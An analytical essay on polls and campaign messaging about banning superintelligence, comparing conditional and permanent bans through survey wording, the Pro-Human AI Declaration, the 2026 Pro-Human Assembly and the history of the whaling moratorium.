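In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. Respondents could not answer "never", so someone who wanted a permanent ban might have agreed because they wanted a prohibition, or disagreed because of the word "until". People also tend to agree with survey statements, which probably raised the 69% figure a little.

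Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal shortly after they announced it. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, and 25% opposed this. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The firm asked about the pause and the ban together, so voters could not express support for only one of them.

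Support was 69% for a ban "until" conditions are met and 68% for a permanent one. Yet when Bryson Gillette offered both answers, only 30% chose "never". If opinion had not changed much in the meantime, more than half of those who backed the permanent ban would have preferred a conditional one. Some of them may think a ban that lasts too long is better than none. Others may have supported the pause and paid little attention to the word "permanently".

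Opposition to the permanent ban was much higher, at 25% compared with 9%. The word "never" may partly explain the difference, but so may how easy it was to avoid answering, since 22% took neither side in the institute's poll and only 7% in the other. The polls were also seven months apart.

In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, so at least 47% supported both. Campaigners treat a ban and a licensing scheme as alternatives, but many people may see both as precautions.

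Other polls have not asked about the end of a ban at all, though campaigners could easily cite them as if they had:

- In December 2025, Fox News gave voters only two choices, careful development or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. As Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, about eight in ten chose careful development, which could mean anything from light rules to a ban.
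- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The question was about AI in general, so the answer is compatible with wanting superintelligence banned.
- In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette found that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Some of them might object less to a public project.
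- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC also arrived at 64%, but theirs is the share who think AI is developing too fast, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports.

One survey did include both "stop" and "delay" and got a very different balance. In Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of 1,787 readers said people must stop AI development now because the risks were too great, and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. But "stop now" is not quite the same as "never", and because these readers chose to take part, the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

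Most of the polls on banning superintelligence come from organisations that want restrictions or sympathise with them, but the majorities are too large for wording alone to explain. The polls are good evidence that Americans want companies to hold back, but weak evidence about when, if ever, Americans would want a ban to end.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Pro-Human Assembly

The mixed coalition shares a text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose website listed 908 individual signers and 313 organisations in early December. The signers want a conditional ban, with superintelligence "prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

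Several of the other principles have no "until" clause. Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and nobody may design AI that can improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Another principle forbids AI development that would irreversibly limit people's control over their future. So even after both conditions were met, developers could build only a superintelligence that people could overrule and switch off. Anthony Aguirre, who signed, has written that humanity might one day choose a "more sovereign" AI, which these principles would probably rule out.

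The signers include Roman Yampolskiy, who wants a permanent ban, and Yoshua Bengio, who hopes to advance safely towards superintelligence. Yampolskiy could sign because he believes the safety condition will never be met. Mustafa Suleyman, who set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in 2025, signed too. He says he wants a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under human control, so he presumably expects to meet the conditions, or does not think they apply to what he is building.

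In the preamble, the signers complain that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Joe Allen, who warns Steve Bannon's audience about transhumanism, would agree. Malo Bourgon's signature is more surprising, because he is the chief executive of MIRI, whose founder wants to enhance human intelligence. Bourgon may think the drafters didn't mean to include voluntary enhancement in "altering" humanity. Or he may have agreed with enough of the 33 principles to sign anyway.

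The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, was more careful. Its Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and published its own statement alongside them, in which it called work an essential element of human dignity and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The institute would not be satisfied by a safe superintelligence that took everybody's job, but it did not ask for a permanent ban.

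On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought the coalition together in Washington for a day-long Pro-Human Assembly. The aim was to get Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, was due to appear with Sanders and Bannon (Curi 2026, in *Scoop*).

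Sanders told the meeting that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But they disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its supply of chips. A worldwide ban needs China's agreement, so the two men would have to settle this disagreement before the length of the ban mattered. Opponents of human cloning also disagreed about something other than how long a ban should last.

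### What each message gains and costs

A campaigner who says "not yet" can recruit scientists who have spent their careers on AI and hope it will do great things. Stuart Russell could sign the 2025 statement and describe it as a simple request for adequate safety measures. Campaigners can also answer the charge that they hate technology, since they are asking for the same evidence that people expect of a new medicine. The message also fits public opinion. When Bryson Gillette asked the public who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked near the top.

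The drawback of a "not yet" message is that companies can reply that the safety work is nearly done. If Anthropic announced next year that its researchers could reliably detect most of a model's problems, as Dario Amodei has hoped, a "not yet" campaign would have to explain to voters why "most" was not enough. It would be arguing about technical evidence with people who know the systems better and can afford more advertising. About one American in five does not trust anyone for guidance on AI safety, so independent experts would not persuade everybody.

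The message also tends to lose its less convenient conditions. The declaration's website summarises the February poll as showing that 69% want superintelligence prohibited "until proven safe". This leaves out the requirement for public support and replaces scientific consensus with proof. A slogan has to be short, but a company could later hold the campaign to the shorter version.

"Never" is easier to explain than "not yet" and harder to undermine, because its advocates do not have to define what counts as a consensus and a successful safety test does not weaken their case. It also suits religious and humanist supporters, whose objections are moral. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have found that people who see a political issue as a matter of right and wrong are more likely to vote and less willing to compromise. Such conviction would help a campaign keep its volunteers,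 but it would not help the members of a coalition agree.

Advocates of "never" ask people to give up the benefits of superintelligence as well as the risks. More than half of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Campaigners can promise that tool AI will provide most of the cures, but they cannot show that it will. A permanent ban is also easier for opponents to attack. Peter Thiel's word "Luddite" is unfair to Bengio but a much better fit for H.F., who wanted people to accept aging and death.

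A third option is not to say whether or when the ban would end, as ControlAI does in the British bill. A bishop who is waiting for virtuous machines and a former defence secretary who is worried about national security can then support the same campaign without discussing what would satisfy them. This works well while the ban is far from becoming law. Supporters will quarrel later, probably at a bad moment, when a company says its system is safe and journalists ask the campaign's leaders whether they agree. Until then, opponents can make their own claims about how long the ban would last, and they will usually say it would be permanent.

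### Whether a pause would become permanent

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously oppose a pause because they expect others to make it permanent. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, described this worry in "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", a September 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He divided past moratoriums into those that were soon lifted, such as the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. He thought that campaigning for a general pause could make an indefinite one more likely, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good.

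The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar fear, though he was friendlier to a pause. He wrote the next month that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI, humanity had a greater than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, for example because of engineered diseases. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. For someone with these estimates, it matters a great deal whether the allies who help start a pause will also help end it.

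Whaling is probably the best example of what they fear. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. It also agreed to keep the rule under review, on the best scientific advice, and to consider new catch limits by 1990. The commission's scientists developed a very cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely kill. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to reopen commercial hunting. By 1994 several governments, including Australia's, opposed commercial whaling even where whales were plentiful.

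A "not yet" rule with a scientific condition and a review date thus became a "never" rule in practice, without a change to its text. This happened partly because new catch limits need a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the members can block them. If a treaty on superintelligence had the same voting rule, and governments divided as Americans did in 2025, the 30% who say "never" could keep the ban in place by themselves.

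Advocates of a pause can reasonably answer that whaling was a small and declining industry by 1982. Most governments lost nothing by keeping the moratorium, and those that wanted to continue whaling found ways around it. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019. The pause in recombinant DNA research is a closer match in this respect, because many scientists wanted to resume their experiments. They met in California in February 1975, agreed on safety rules, and had mostly done so by the following year. Superintelligence has richer and more impatient backers than either, so a pause seems more likely to end too early than too late.

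Advocates can also point out that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible, although Alexander could answer that a civilisation in steep decline may be unable to lift it.

A more practical answer is to write the procedure for ending the pause into the law. The history of whaling suggests that a review date is not enough. The law would also have to require a vote by a certain date and let a simple majority decide. People who want a permanent ban would dislike such a clause, and "not yet" supporters could learn a good deal about their allies from their reaction.

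### Whether "not yet" concedes the principle

People in the "never" camp have the opposite fear. If they campaign for years on the slogan "not until it is safe", they teach the public that safety is the only question. When a company meets the condition, they will have to say that they had other objections all along, and they will seem to be changing their demands. Stuart Newman had a similar worry about the proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing.

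Genome editing gives this fear some support, since committees dropped the condition about social consensus and kept the one about safety. So does the press release in which the Future of Life Institute counted the 30% who said "never" as people waiting for scientists to agree.

On the other hand, a moral objection can survive a long campaign about safety. The moratorium on whaling was justified largely by the danger to whale stocks, but governments went on opposing whaling after scientists had dealt with that danger. "Never" supporters could also limit the damage by stating their other objections alongside the joint demand, as the AFL-CIO did with the declaration.

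### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a conditional ban on superintelligence with a permanent one. The closest evidence concerns pauses. In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the question's framing. Every framing described a pause, so the results do not show how support would change if the question said "permanent".

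A polling firm could run the basic test cheaply by dividing a sample at random, asking one half about a ban "until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it" and the other half about a ban "for ever", and keeping everything else the same. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, it would need about 1,400 people in each half, not many more than Data for Progress interviewed in total.

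Campaigners also need to know whether support lasts, because many respondents have never thought about superintelligence before the interview and may not hold the same opinion a week later. A better experiment would return to both groups and tell them that a company's system had passed its safety tests. Those who had seen the "until" version might be more willing to end the ban, as the "never" camp fears, or they might find that they did not want superintelligence anyway.
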